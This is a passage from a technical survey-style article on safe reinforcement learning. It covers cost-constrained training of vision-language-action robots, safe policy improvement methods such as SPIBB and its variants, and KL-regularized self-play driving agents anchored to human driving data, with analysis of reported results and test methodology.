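One response is SafeVLA, which trains the model for task reward with a separate limit on each kind of safety cost, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) compares SafeVLA with unconstrained training and with its own method, starting all three from the same pretrained policies. The ShieldVLA method estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its present situation. Training optimizes only the reward if it can, and only the return to safety if it can't.

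In a task where a simulated arm reaches past an obstacle, the average safety cost per episode was 45.0 without constraints, 13.4 with SafeVLA and 3.5 with ShieldVLA. In a household fetching task, the costs were 14.1, 8.98 and 5.50. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57% relative to SafeVLA over five tasks, but averaging the reductions in their results table gives about 47%. Even with ShieldVLA, the arm reached its target without a violation in only 45% of episodes. These models use the pretrained policy mainly as a starting point, so the results support explicit cost limits more than staying near a baseline.

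### Somebody has to write the cost

SPACE can learn from an unsafe demonstrator only because someone has already defined what counts as unsafe. The baseline no longer defines safety, and as the KL budget grows, it provides much less protection against dangers the definition leaves out. In the car-racing task, the constraint cost counted only uses of the brake, so an agent that left the track without braking would have incurred no cost. The human player had been told to stay in the lane, but the cost did not include lane-keeping, and by the end of training the SPACE agent was moving away from the player's policy.

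A good cost function is difficult to write even when the danger is obvious. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) notes that designers often lack a continuous measure of how badly a situation violates a constraint, and starts from a plain-language description instead. *SafeDojo* (2026) estimates collision risk from a video model's predictions of the outcomes of a robot's actions. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) infers the constraints from safe demonstrations and reports costs 30–92% below those of an unconstrained comparison method.

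Tayal and Nambi have a vision-language model score each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. They weight the questions by hand. When they replaced these scores with a signal that only showed whether a collision had occurred, a wheeled robot's average safety cost fell from 6.90 to 2.80, but its success rate also fell, from 54% to 31%. The robot, the task and the rest of the training method stayed the same.

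## Improving on recorded behaviour without doing worse than it

A constraint cost sets a fixed standard of safety, but research on safe policy improvement uses a relative one. A new policy counts as safe if, with high probability, it earns almost as much reward as the policy that produced the records. This research concerns offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't test a policy before people use it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives crop management and clinical tests as examples. A treatment may take years to show its effects, so a bad policy could do damage for a long time before anyone noticed.

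### The guarantee

Let ρ(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π in the real environment, with later rewards discounted. If π_b is the baseline policy and π is the new one, the guarantee is

P[ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here, ζ is the largest loss the engineers will accept, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. If the baseline earns 100 per episode, ζ is 5 and δ is 0.05, then with at least 95% probability the new policy earns 95 or more on average. The uncertainty comes from the limited records, which may misrepresent the environment. The guarantee does not cover single episodes, because ρ is an average over all the episodes the policy might produce.

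*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) proposed choosing the policy that improves most on the baseline in the least favourable environment that fits the records. That problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Laroche and colleagues used a simpler rule instead of searching for the best such policy.

### Keeping the baseline where records are scarce

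Ordinary offline learning uses the records to estimate how the environment responds to each action, then picks the best policy in that estimated model. This goes wrong with actions that the records contain only once or twice, because some of them look far better than they are by chance, and the optimizer picks those.

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), an algorithm by Laroche and colleagues, counts how often each action appears in the records for each situation. If the count is below a chosen minimum, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. All the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value (the total reward expected after taking it) among those that meet the minimum. The algorithm then re-estimates the values under the new policy and reassigns the probabilities, repeating both steps until the policy stops changing.

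Here is one such step in a situation with three actions and a minimum count of 10:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Times recorded | 50 | 40 | 2 |
| Estimated value | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| New probability, unconstrained | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New probability, SPIBB | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The unconstrained optimizer assigns all probability to action 3, which was recorded only twice. SPIBB keeps action 3 at its baseline probability of 0.1 and assigns the remaining 0.9 to action 2, the better of the two well-recorded actions.

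If the first two estimates are right but action 3 is really worth −10, the unconstrained policy earns −10, the baseline 0.06 and the SPIBB policy 0.26. If action 3 is instead worth 5, the baseline earns 1.56 and the SPIBB policy 1.76. The SPIBB policy gains 0.2 over the baseline in both cases because the two policies take action 3 equally often, so its value doesn't affect the difference between them. In the second case, however, the SPIBB policy misses most of the available reward, since always taking action 3 would earn 5.

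A variant may lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it. If the estimate for action 3 were 0.5, the variant would drop that action and always take action 2. The variant has no safety proof, but it did better than the original in most of the experiments.

The first experiment used a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent had to reach the opposite corner but moved in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records at each of several sizes and trained policies on each set. Ordinary offline learning beat the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from some large sets. RaMDP, a comparison method that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely recorded actions, had one of the best averages, but on small sets its worst 1% of policies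 fell below the baseline. It also needed a penalty setting of almost exactly 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary offline learning, and at 0.004 its policies kept the agent in the well-recorded middle of the grid instead of moving it towards the goal.

The worst 1% of SPIBB policies performed at least as well as the baseline, except with a low minimum count and only ten recorded episodes. On randomly generated problems, SPIBB was too cautious when the baseline was poor and there was little recorded data, since almost any change would have helped. When the baseline was nearly optimal, SPIBB was the only method whose worst policies stayed reasonably close to the baseline's performance.

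### How much data the proof needs

Laroche and colleagues proved that SPIBB meets the guarantee with

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)] − (predicted improvement),

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, V the largest possible total reward, γ the discount factor and N the minimum count. The predicted improvement is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated model.

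The grid has 25 squares and four actions, γ is 0.95, and no policy can earn more than 1. With δ at 0.05 and a minimum count of 20, one of the settings in the experiment, the first term is about 128. A guarantee of losing no more than 128 is worthless when the largest possible loss is 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 33 million recordings of every action that the algorithm may change. SPIBB's good results on the grid therefore support the rule itself, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

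In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) tested the bounds of several such algorithms and likewise concluded that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data. They also found a mistake in the theory of Soft-SPIBB, a popular successor that Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. Soft-SPIBB replaces the yes-or-no minimum count with a gradual limit. It may change the probability of any action, but the changes in each situation, weighted by the uncertainty about each action, cannot total more than a fixed amount.

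Nadjahi and colleagues called this method provably safe. Their proof assumes that the agent's next situation is, on average, less than 1/γ times as uncertain as its present one. Scholl and colleagues gave a counterexample in which one situation leads to n others with equal probability. Each of the n gets about 1/n of the records, and since uncertainty falls with the square root of the count, each is about √n times as uncertain. When γ is 0.95, the assumption limits the factor to about 1.05, but even two equally likely outcomes give about 1.41. Scholl and colleagues proved safety for a modified version, but the version that performed best in their tests has no safety proof.

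### When the baseline is unknown

SPIBB needs the baseline's exact probabilities, which engineers have if the baseline is a program. If doctors or call-centre staff produced the records, nobody can write their policy down. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate it from the same records:

estimated probability of an action = times recorded in that situation / total records of that situation.

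This is behavioural cloning by counting. Where the records don't contain a situation at all, every action gets the same probability.

In the three-action example, the counts of 50, 40 and 2 give estimated action probabilities of 0.54, 0.43 and 0.02. SPIBB would then take action 2 with probability 0.98 and action 3 with probability 0.02, although the demonstrator's true probability of taking action 3 is 0.1. Because the two policies take action 3 at different rates, its value no longer cancels when they are compared. If action 3 is as good as it looks, the new policy earns about 1.48, less than the demonstrator's 1.56.

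Simão and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds against the demonstrator's true policy, with a larger permitted loss:

new ζ = old ζ + [2R / (1 − γ)] × √[(3 × S × A + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2M)].

R is the largest reward in one step, M is the number of recorded episodes, and the chance of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. The formula uses the number of episodes rather than the number of steps because steps within an episode depend on one another, and a few very long episodes may all be unusual in the same way. No choice of minimum count removes the extra term. If one did, engineers could pretend that an optimal policy had produced an empty set of records and obtain a guarantee of near-optimal performance.

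The extra term is also very large. With 50 situations and four actions (the size of the random test problems), γ = 0.95, R = 1 and δ′ = 0.05, reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 49 million episodes.

In practice, estimating the baseline did far less harm than this suggests. On the random problems, SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. Simão and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimate sometimes favour the best action, and that when they favour a bad one, the algorithm learns to avoid the situation. With few episodes, however, the worst 1% of policies were clearly worse with the estimated baseline.

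The harder test was a simulated helicopter with nine actions, whose position and speed vary continuously. Exact counts are impossible, so the algorithm estimates them by adding up the times an action was recorded in nearby situations, giving closer ones more weight. This again raises the problem that the distance between situations may not reflect the differences that matter, and the theorems no longer apply. Simão and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator, itself a program. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 sets of records of each size. Rewards ranged from −1 to 10, and the demonstrator averaged 2.27.

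| Method | Average reward, 3,000 steps | Policies better than demonstrator | Average reward, 10,000 steps | Policies better than demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, cloned baseline | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB, cloned baseline | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
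| RaMDP | 0.37 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 87.6% |
| Double-DQN (unconstrained) | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |

The cloned policy flew much worse than the demonstrator, but with 10,000 recorded steps, an agent constrained by it nearly always beat the demonstrator. With 3,000 steps, SPIBB with the cloned baseline did worse than the demonstrator in about four runs out of ten. A team with one small set of records would not know whether its new policy was better or worse than the demonstrator.

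### Losing little while learning

An agent that learns by acting can do worse than the baseline during training even if it ends up better. Dey, Pendurkar and colleagues (2022), in *A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret*, try to keep this loss small. They define it as

baseline regret = expected sum over steps of max(baseline's reward − agent's reward, 0).

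If the baseline earns 1 at each of three steps and the agent earns 0, 3 and 1, the agent has the higher total, 4 to 3, but still has a regret of 1 because later gains do not offset earlier losses.

In JIRL, the baseline controller proposes an action at every step. The agent acts only if its uncertainty is fairly low and its chosen action is close to the baseline's. Otherwise the baseline acts. The test covers several recent steps together, because small steering differences that each look harmless can add up and take a car off the road.

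Whenever the baseline acts, the agent also trains on an invented record, in which it took its own preferred action and received a reduced reward:

reduced reward = r − |r| × [1 − exp(−distance between the two actions / σ²)].

If the reward r is 1, the distance is 0.05 and σ² is 0.1, the reduced reward is about 0.61. The agent therefore learns to imitate the baseline at first and takes control more often as it becomes more certain.

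Dey and colleagues compared JIRL with agents that first imitated the baseline and then trained with a standard algorithm. In a moon-landing game, JIRL's total regret was 2,863, compared with 60,744 for the other agents, a factor of 21 lower. For a simulated walking robot, the factor was only 2, and nearly all of JIRL's regret came after the agent had taken full control. On a real model car, 45 minutes of training cut the average lap from 13.5 seconds to 9.4. JIRL failed to beat only one baseline, a lane-keeping policy in a driving simulator, which was also the only baseline cloned from a human expert.

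JIRL does not guarantee that it will do no worse than the recorded behaviour. Dey and colleagues argue that no such guarantee is possible without assumptions about the environment, because an untried action may be arbitrarily bad. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove steady improvement for agents that learn by acting, under conditions on how accurately the agent models its environment. But they limit how far each update can move from the agent's current policy, not from a fixed baseline, so many small updates can still take the agent far from its original policy.

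### Better on average, with more disasters

All these guarantees and regrets are defined in terms of reward, and a policy can earn more reward while causing more disasters. Suppose a baseline policy earns 10 points per helicopter flight, but one flight in 1,000 ends in a crash that takes away 100 points. It averages 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 9.9 points per flight. A new policy flies faster and earns 11 points, but crashes once in 100 flights, so it averages 11 − 0.01 × 100 = 10.0. The new policy crashes ten times as often as the baseline but still satisfies the guarantee, even with ζ at 0.

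If the penalty for a crash were 1,000 points, the averages would be 9 and 1, and the new policy would fail. As with the self-driving car's fines, the outcome depends on the size of the penalty, and the records must also contain some crashes to learn from. Even with the original penalty, a permitted loss ζ of 1 would let the crash rate rise by one flight in 100 without any gain in speed. The worst-1% results of Laroche and colleagues don't show whether a policy avoids rare crashes, because they rank whole policies by average reward, and a policy that crashes on rare flights can still have a good average.

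Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) address this in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* by requiring the guarantee to hold for each objective separately. If crashes are a separate objective, the faster helicopter policy fails whenever the permitted increase in the crash rate is below 0.9 percentage points. They tested this on grids with randomly placed pits, where a policy failed if it reached the goal more slowly or spent more time in pits than the baseline. Optimizing a weighted sum of the two objectives often failed, regardless of the amount of data. With well-chosen settings, their method kept failures below the 10% limit.

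They also applied it to the hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One objective was survival, and the other penalized treatments that doctors had rarely given. In 722 of the model's 750 patient conditions, doctors usually gave no vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. A policy optimized for survival alone recommended vasopressors in 562 of those 722 conditions, and more than half of those recommendations were for large doses. One of the new method's policies, which weighted both objectives equally, recommended vasopressors in 93.

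Much of that difference comes from adding the second objective. When the two objectives had equal weight, plain optimization without a guarantee scored about the same as the new method on both. But when the user gave weight only to survival, plain optimization doubled the penalty for rare treatments, while the guarantee kept the new method's penalty at the doctors' level. All these scores are estimates from old records, and Satija and colleagues warn against reading them as a sign that the policies are ready for patients.

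Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SPIBB assumes a safe baseline. They add a shield, a rule that forbids actions too likely to lead to an unsafe state. They first turn each estimated probability into a range. If an action was recorded 50 times and led to some outcome in 10 of them, the true probability of that outcome might be anywhere from about 0 to 0.48 at a typical confidence setting. The algorithm assumes the worst values in these ranges and removes actions whose risk exceeds a threshold from both the baseline and the new policy.

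In a Pac-Man-like maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded policies scored better than the average unshielded policy at every data size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Designers have to supply a list of unsafe states and a map of which transitions are possible. The shield applies its risk threshold, which was 20% in three of the four tests, to each step separately, so the total risk over an episode can exceed it.

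## Driving: simulated practice held near human drivers

Self-driving car companies have far more recordings to imitate than a hospital or a helicopter team could collect. But ordinary driving contains few crashes and near misses, so a cloned policy gets little practice in the situations where mistakes do the most harm. Simulation can supply that practice. In self-play, copies of one agent control all the vehicles in a simulated scene, and each must cope with the others as they improve. The copies may, however, settle on habits that suit one another but not people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. To discourage such habits, they keep the agent's behavior close to a policy cloned from human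 drivers.

### Half an hour of human driving

The recordings came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of nine-second traffic scenes recorded by cars from the self-driving company Waymo. Cornelisse and colleagues used 200 scenes, 30 minutes in total, and took from each only the path of the recording car, which an expert human drove. The sensors tracked the other vehicles less accurately, and the skill of their drivers was unknown. Behavioural cloning on this data produced the baseline policy, which the researchers call the anchor.

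They then froze the baseline and trained a new agent from scratch. It controls every road user in a scene, up to 32 of them, and chooses ten times a second how far each one moves and turns. The reward is very simple:

- +1 for coming within 2 metres of the destination
- −1 for a collision or for leaving the road
- 0 otherwise

Training minimizes

PPO loss + λ × average of KL(baseline‖agent) over the situations the agent visits.

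PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and minimizing its loss raises the expected reward. The penalty's weight, λ, is 0.075. The reward has no terms for lanes, following distances or giving way, so the agent has to learn those from the baseline.

The agent practised for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving at a tenth of a second per step. This took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

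The baseline drives badly. In replayed traffic, the policy cloned from 30 minutes of data reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, while the agent trained to stay near it did so in 97%. A strict limit on departing from such a weak baseline would have kept most of its mistakes, whereas a light penalty lets the reward override them.

The 30-minute figure covers only the human driving that the baseline imitated. The simulator also took its road maps, starting positions and destinations from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes. On 200 difficult test scenes, the agent caused a collision in 34.6% of runs after practising on 10 recorded scenes, and in 2.6% after practising on 50,000. The baseline imitated the same 30 minutes of driving in both cases.

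### Fewer collisions at fault, more cars off the road

For the main test, Cornelisse and colleagues used 10,000 scenes that the agent had not practised on. The agent drove the recording car while every other road user repeated its recorded movements. They counted a collision as the agent's fault if, at impact, the other vehicle was in front of the agent and the agent was moving towards it. A run was clean if the agent reached its destination without being in a collision or leaving the road.

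| Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-play only) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days (SMART, imitation) | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

With 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, a larger drop than the reported margins of error (0.5 and 0.3 percentage points) could explain. The comparison method, SMART, was trained by imitation on 52 days of driving, with some further tuning in simulation, and caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. Its share of clean runs was low mainly because of runs that never reached the destination.

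However, off-road events rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, and the share of clean runs barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%. Half an hour of human driving therefore changed the kind of failure much more than the number of failures. With 30 hours, the share of clean runs rose to 97.6%.

Both collision counts are needed to interpret the 10-minute result. At-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 1.4%, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. Collisions that were not the agent's fault under the rule therefore rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. Speed probably explains part of this increase, because a slower car spends more time among replayed vehicles that will not brake for it. Agents trained with the penalty took 6.4 seconds on average to reach their destination, compared with 3.8 seconds for the agent trained without human data.

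The total collision count is too harsh when a recorded car drives into the back of an agent that has sensibly slowed down. The at-fault count can be too lenient, because it excludes collisions where the other car is not in front of the agent. It leaves out cases where the agent pulls out of a side street and a crossing car hits its door, or where the agent brakes hard for no reason and is hit from behind. A low at-fault rate is good evidence that the agent seldom drives into things, but much weaker evidence that it avoids putting others in danger.

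Cornelisse and colleagues also estimated the severity of at-fault collisions from the change in speed at impact. With human data, the average change fell from 2.10 to 1.78 metres per second, and the largest from 14.8 to 7.4. The share of collisions above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises considerably, fell from 23.3% to 2.0% (about one crash). The severe crashes seem to have come from the rushing, which the penalty reduced.

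Even the best of these agents is far from ready for real roads. It has an at-fault collision in 0.7% of nine-second scenes, or about one every 21 minutes of recorded traffic.

### What the direction of the penalty allows

The penalty is KL(baseline‖agent), which mainly penalizes an agent for giving up things the baseline does. The natural choice for safety would be KL(agent‖baseline). To illustrate the difference, the two agents below depart from the baseline in different ways at a junction where a driver can wait, go, or mount the kerb to get round the queue.

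| | Wait | Go | Mount the kerb | KL(baseline‖agent) | KL(agent‖baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.000001 | – | – |
| Impatient agent | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 2.62 | 1.14 |
| Kerb-mounting agent | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.06 |

KL(baseline‖agent) penalizes the impatient agent, which has almost stopped waiting, 25 times as heavily as the agent that drives over the kerb. KL(agent‖baseline) penalizes them about equally.

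This suits Cornelisse and colleagues' aim of making the agent compatible with human drivers. In their videos, the agents trained with the penalty keep longer following distances, avoid cutting in and give way at junctions. An agent that only maximizes reward has little reason to drive this way, because it would slow it down.

The same penalty is a weak safety limit. Suppose the agent gives 1% of its probability to an action the baseline never takes, and scales its other probabilities down to match. The divergence is −ln(0.99), or 0.01 nats, whether the new action is a harmless wiggle or a turn into oncoming traffic. At ten decisions a second, the agent has a 60% chance of taking the action at least once in nine seconds. The −1 in the reward therefore has to prevent harmful actions, and it can do so only if the simulator registers the harm as a collision or as leaving the road.

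The penalty also discourages the agent from dropping the baseline's mistakes. If a badly cloned baseline drifts towards the kerb with probability 0.1 and the agent cuts this to 0.001, KL(baseline‖agent) is 0.37 nats, while KL(agent‖baseline) is 0.10. This may help explain the extra off-road events. Errors in the recorded actions may also have contributed. When Cornelisse and colleagues converted the human driving into the simulator's fixed set of actions and replayed it, the car left the road in 1.2% of scenes, close to the rate of 1.1–1.4% for agents trained with the penalty.

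The penalty also does not work as a KL budget. The method averages the per-step values over the situations the agent visits. For them to add up to the KL divergence between whole episodes in this direction, the average would have to be over the situations the baseline visits. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each step and adding the results does give a bound, but at 0.01 nats a step it passes 100% after 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds of driving.

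Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, trained self-play agents with the penalty in the other order. Their baseline was a much larger imitation model trained on the Waymo recordings, which sees the whole scene while each agent sees only its surroundings. They also tried rewarding the agent for each action by the logarithm of the probability the baseline gave it. With that reward in place of the KL penalty, the agents' behaviour became less varied and its overall realism did not improve. The algebra suggests why:

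−KL(agent‖baseline) = average log-probability under the baseline + entropy of the agent's policy.

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability across actions. Without the entropy term, the agent does best by always choosing the baseline's most probable action, whereas human drivers in the same position do different things.

Adding the KL penalty to the task reward raised a standard realism score from 0.70 to 0.73. It also cut the distance between the recorded paths and the agent's closest attempts from about 14 metres to 4. The baseline had a collision rate of 6% and an off-road rate of 9%, and the agents had lower rates of both. These results don't show which order is safer, because the two projects also used different baselines, simulators and amounts of practice.

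### A clone with 98% accuracy

The idea of combining self-play with half an hour of human driving came from a smaller experiment, *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024). Its cloned policy matched 97–99% of the human drivers' actions in the recordings. When the policy drove the same cars through the same 200 scenes, it left the road in 11% of them and collided in 6%. In 10,000 new scenes, where it drove a randomly chosen car among replayed traffic, it left the road in 19% of runs and collided in 14%.

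Covariate shift probably explains part of the trouble, since even at 98% accuracy an 80-step scene has about an 80% chance of at least one wrong action. Part also came from the recordings, because even a perfect copy of the actions reconstructed from them would have driven badly. The dataset stores positions, so Cornelisse and Vinitsky had to infer the steering and acceleration that would have produced them, then round each to a coarse grid. When they replayed these actions in 2,000 scenes, the recording car left the road in 9.2% and collided in 3.3%, although the real driver had done neither.

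Self-play corrected many of these mistakes. In the new scenes with replayed traffic, the agent penalized for departing from the baseline left the road in 9.3% of runs, half the baseline's rate. Its collision rate was 14.7%, about the same as the baseline's. An agent trained without the penalty had a much higher collision rate, 27.3%, but left the road less often, in 7.0% of runs. In this 2024 experiment, the penalty already reduced collisions but increased off-road events. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that a heavier penalty led to more off-road events, which they took as a sign that the agent was copying some of the baseline's bad actions.

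The earlier experiment's simulator was slow, taking five days to run 140 million steps. The 2026 agents had about 140 times as much practice and up to 250 times as many scenes. These increases probably explain much of the progress between the two experiments, since the amount of human driving was the same.

### Recordings and rewards at Waymo

At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples from human drivers were not enough for plain behavioural cloning to handle complex driving. To make imitation safer, they altered the recorded driving to create situations such as collisions and cars going off the road, and added training penalties for those outcomes. The resulting policy drove a real car, which shows that an imitated policy with added penalties can work outside a simulator, but the demonstration doesn't provide a crash rate to compare with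 the simulated ones.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, maximizes

expected reward + λ × average log-probability of the human drivers' actions in the recordings.

Raising the second term is equivalent to lowering KL(demonstrator‖agent) in the recorded situations, so the KL divergence has the same direction as in Cornelisse and colleagues' penalty. But this method has no separate baseline policy, and its imitation term applies only in situations where a human drove. In unfamiliar situations, the agent relies mainly on the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues' penalty applies everywhere, including situations where the cloned policy is extrapolating beyond its training data.

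Lu and colleagues used the reward only for safety and left normal driving style to the imitation term. The agent loses reward when it comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, and the loss grows in proportion to how much closer it gets. Passing 0.4 metres from a parked car, for example, reduces the reward by 0.6.

They ranked the scenes by how likely a collision or near miss was and counted a failure whenever the car collided or left the road. These are the results for agents trained on the hardest tenth of the recordings:

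| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL (imitation in simulation) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| SAC (reward only) | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC (both) | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL, an imitation method that trains in simulation to match the human drivers' occupancy measure. Over all scenes, MGAIL failed slightly less often. BC-SAC also covered less of the route, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress made it cover considerably more ground without a large increase in failures. The reward-only agent swerved and accelerated abruptly. In one example, it slowed in the middle of a junction and another car hit it from behind.

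Later work at Waymo suggests that practice in simulation matters more than an explicit penalty for crashing. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, first trained a model to imitate recorded traffic and then let it drive all the vehicles in a scene. The reward at each step was

−(distance from the recorded position) − λ × [1 if the vehicle is in a collision, otherwise 0].

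Peng and colleagues held each simulated vehicle near a recorded path instead of near a baseline policy. They scored collisions by how closely the simulated traffic matched the recordings, where 1 is a perfect match. Their smaller model scored 0.544 after imitation alone. Practice with no collision penalty (λ = 0) raised the score to 0.834, so most of the gain came from learning to stay on course after small errors. The score reached 0.863 with λ at 2 but fell to 0.831 with λ at 10. They suggest that the heavier penalty did worse because collisions are rare and give a noisy signal, while the distance from the recording gives useful feedback at every step.

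### Traffic that cannot react

Nearly all these safety figures come from scenes in which the surrounding traffic replays a recording. Peng and colleagues raise the standard objection that if the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind it keeps going and hits it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures from each of two methods and found that such collisions made up 15 of BC-SAC's and 6 of MGAIL's. Excluding these collisions would widen BC-SAC's lead on the hard scenes, so here the replay made the safer method look worse than it was.

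Replay can also make a humanlike agent look safer than it is. The recorded drivers left room for a car that followed a particular path at a particular time. A car that repeats that path and timing exactly never collides, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky confirmed by replaying the recorded positions. An agent that drives just as carefully but reaches the junction two seconds earlier may find another car in its way. A penalty that pulls the agent towards human timing will therefore reduce collisions in this test even if it doesn't make the agent better at avoiding other cars. In the 2026 experiment, human data cut the agent's average error along the direction of travel from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, so some of the reduction in at-fault collisions may have come from this effect.

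Lu and colleagues defend replay on the grounds that recorded traffic at least reflects human behaviour. They argue that imitation keeps the agent close enough to the original path for the recording to stay realistic, and that ten-second scenes give it little time to drift. This argument is reasonable for an agent trained to imitate, but replay makes comparisons with an agent trained without human data less fair. They also acknowledge that their method doesn't account for how other drivers might respond to unusual behaviour.

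Cornelisse and colleagues reply with the at-fault count and a second test. On their 200 difficult scenes, they replaced the recorded traffic with cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules that follows the lane and keeps a safe gap to the car ahead. These cars can brake for the agent. The differences between the agents became smaller:

| Human driving used | At-fault, replayed traffic | At-fault, reacting traffic | Clean runs, replayed traffic | Clean runs, reacting traffic |
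|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 94.9% | 90.8% |

With a baseline trained on thirty minutes of human driving, at-fault collisions fell by 47% in replayed traffic but by only 26% in traffic that could react. With three hours of data, they fell by 43% in replayed traffic and by 5% in reacting traffic, and the 5% is within the margin of error. The share of clean runs in reacting traffic did not improve until the baseline had 30 hours of data. The benefit is probably real, but smaller and less certain than the replay test suggests. The reacting traffic was also made up of rule-following cars, which may be easier or harder to drive among than human drivers.

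The difficult scenes also weaken the comparison with imitation. When those scenes were run with replayed traffic, SMART caused collisions in 2.7% of runs, about the same as the 2.1–2.8% for the agents trained with human data and self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues nevertheless say that their agents kept the same margin over SMART in the difficult scenes.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained some agents against replayed recordings, in which the other cars never react, instead of in self-play. These agents caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed traffic, a lower rate than any agent in the main test. When copies of the same agent controlled all the vehicles, the rate rose to 0.8–1.2%. A very low collision rate against recordings can therefore mean that the agent has learned to rely on other cars not reacting to it.

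Researchers don't agree on what should replace the recordings. Peng and colleagues ranked 64 driving programs in several kinds of simulated traffic and treated closer agreement with the ranking from replayed traffic as a sign of better simulation. They chose replay as the most neutral standard available because nobody knew how the programs would rank on a real road. Chang and colleagues ran a similar comparison but treated lower agreement with replay as evidence that their simulated drivers reacted more realistically. Without results from real roads, low agreement could equally mean that the simulated drivers were wrong.

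Cornelisse and colleagues accept much of this. They note that some collisions in the difficult scenes were almost impossible to avoid because a recorded car cut abruptly into the agent's lane. They also note that nobody has settled what counts as a fair test of collision avoidance, and they leave open how far their results would apply to real roads. In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky had suggested an intermediate step in which people drive alongside the agent in virtual reality.

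## Traffic, epidemics and blood glucose: holding back an agent with a flawed reward

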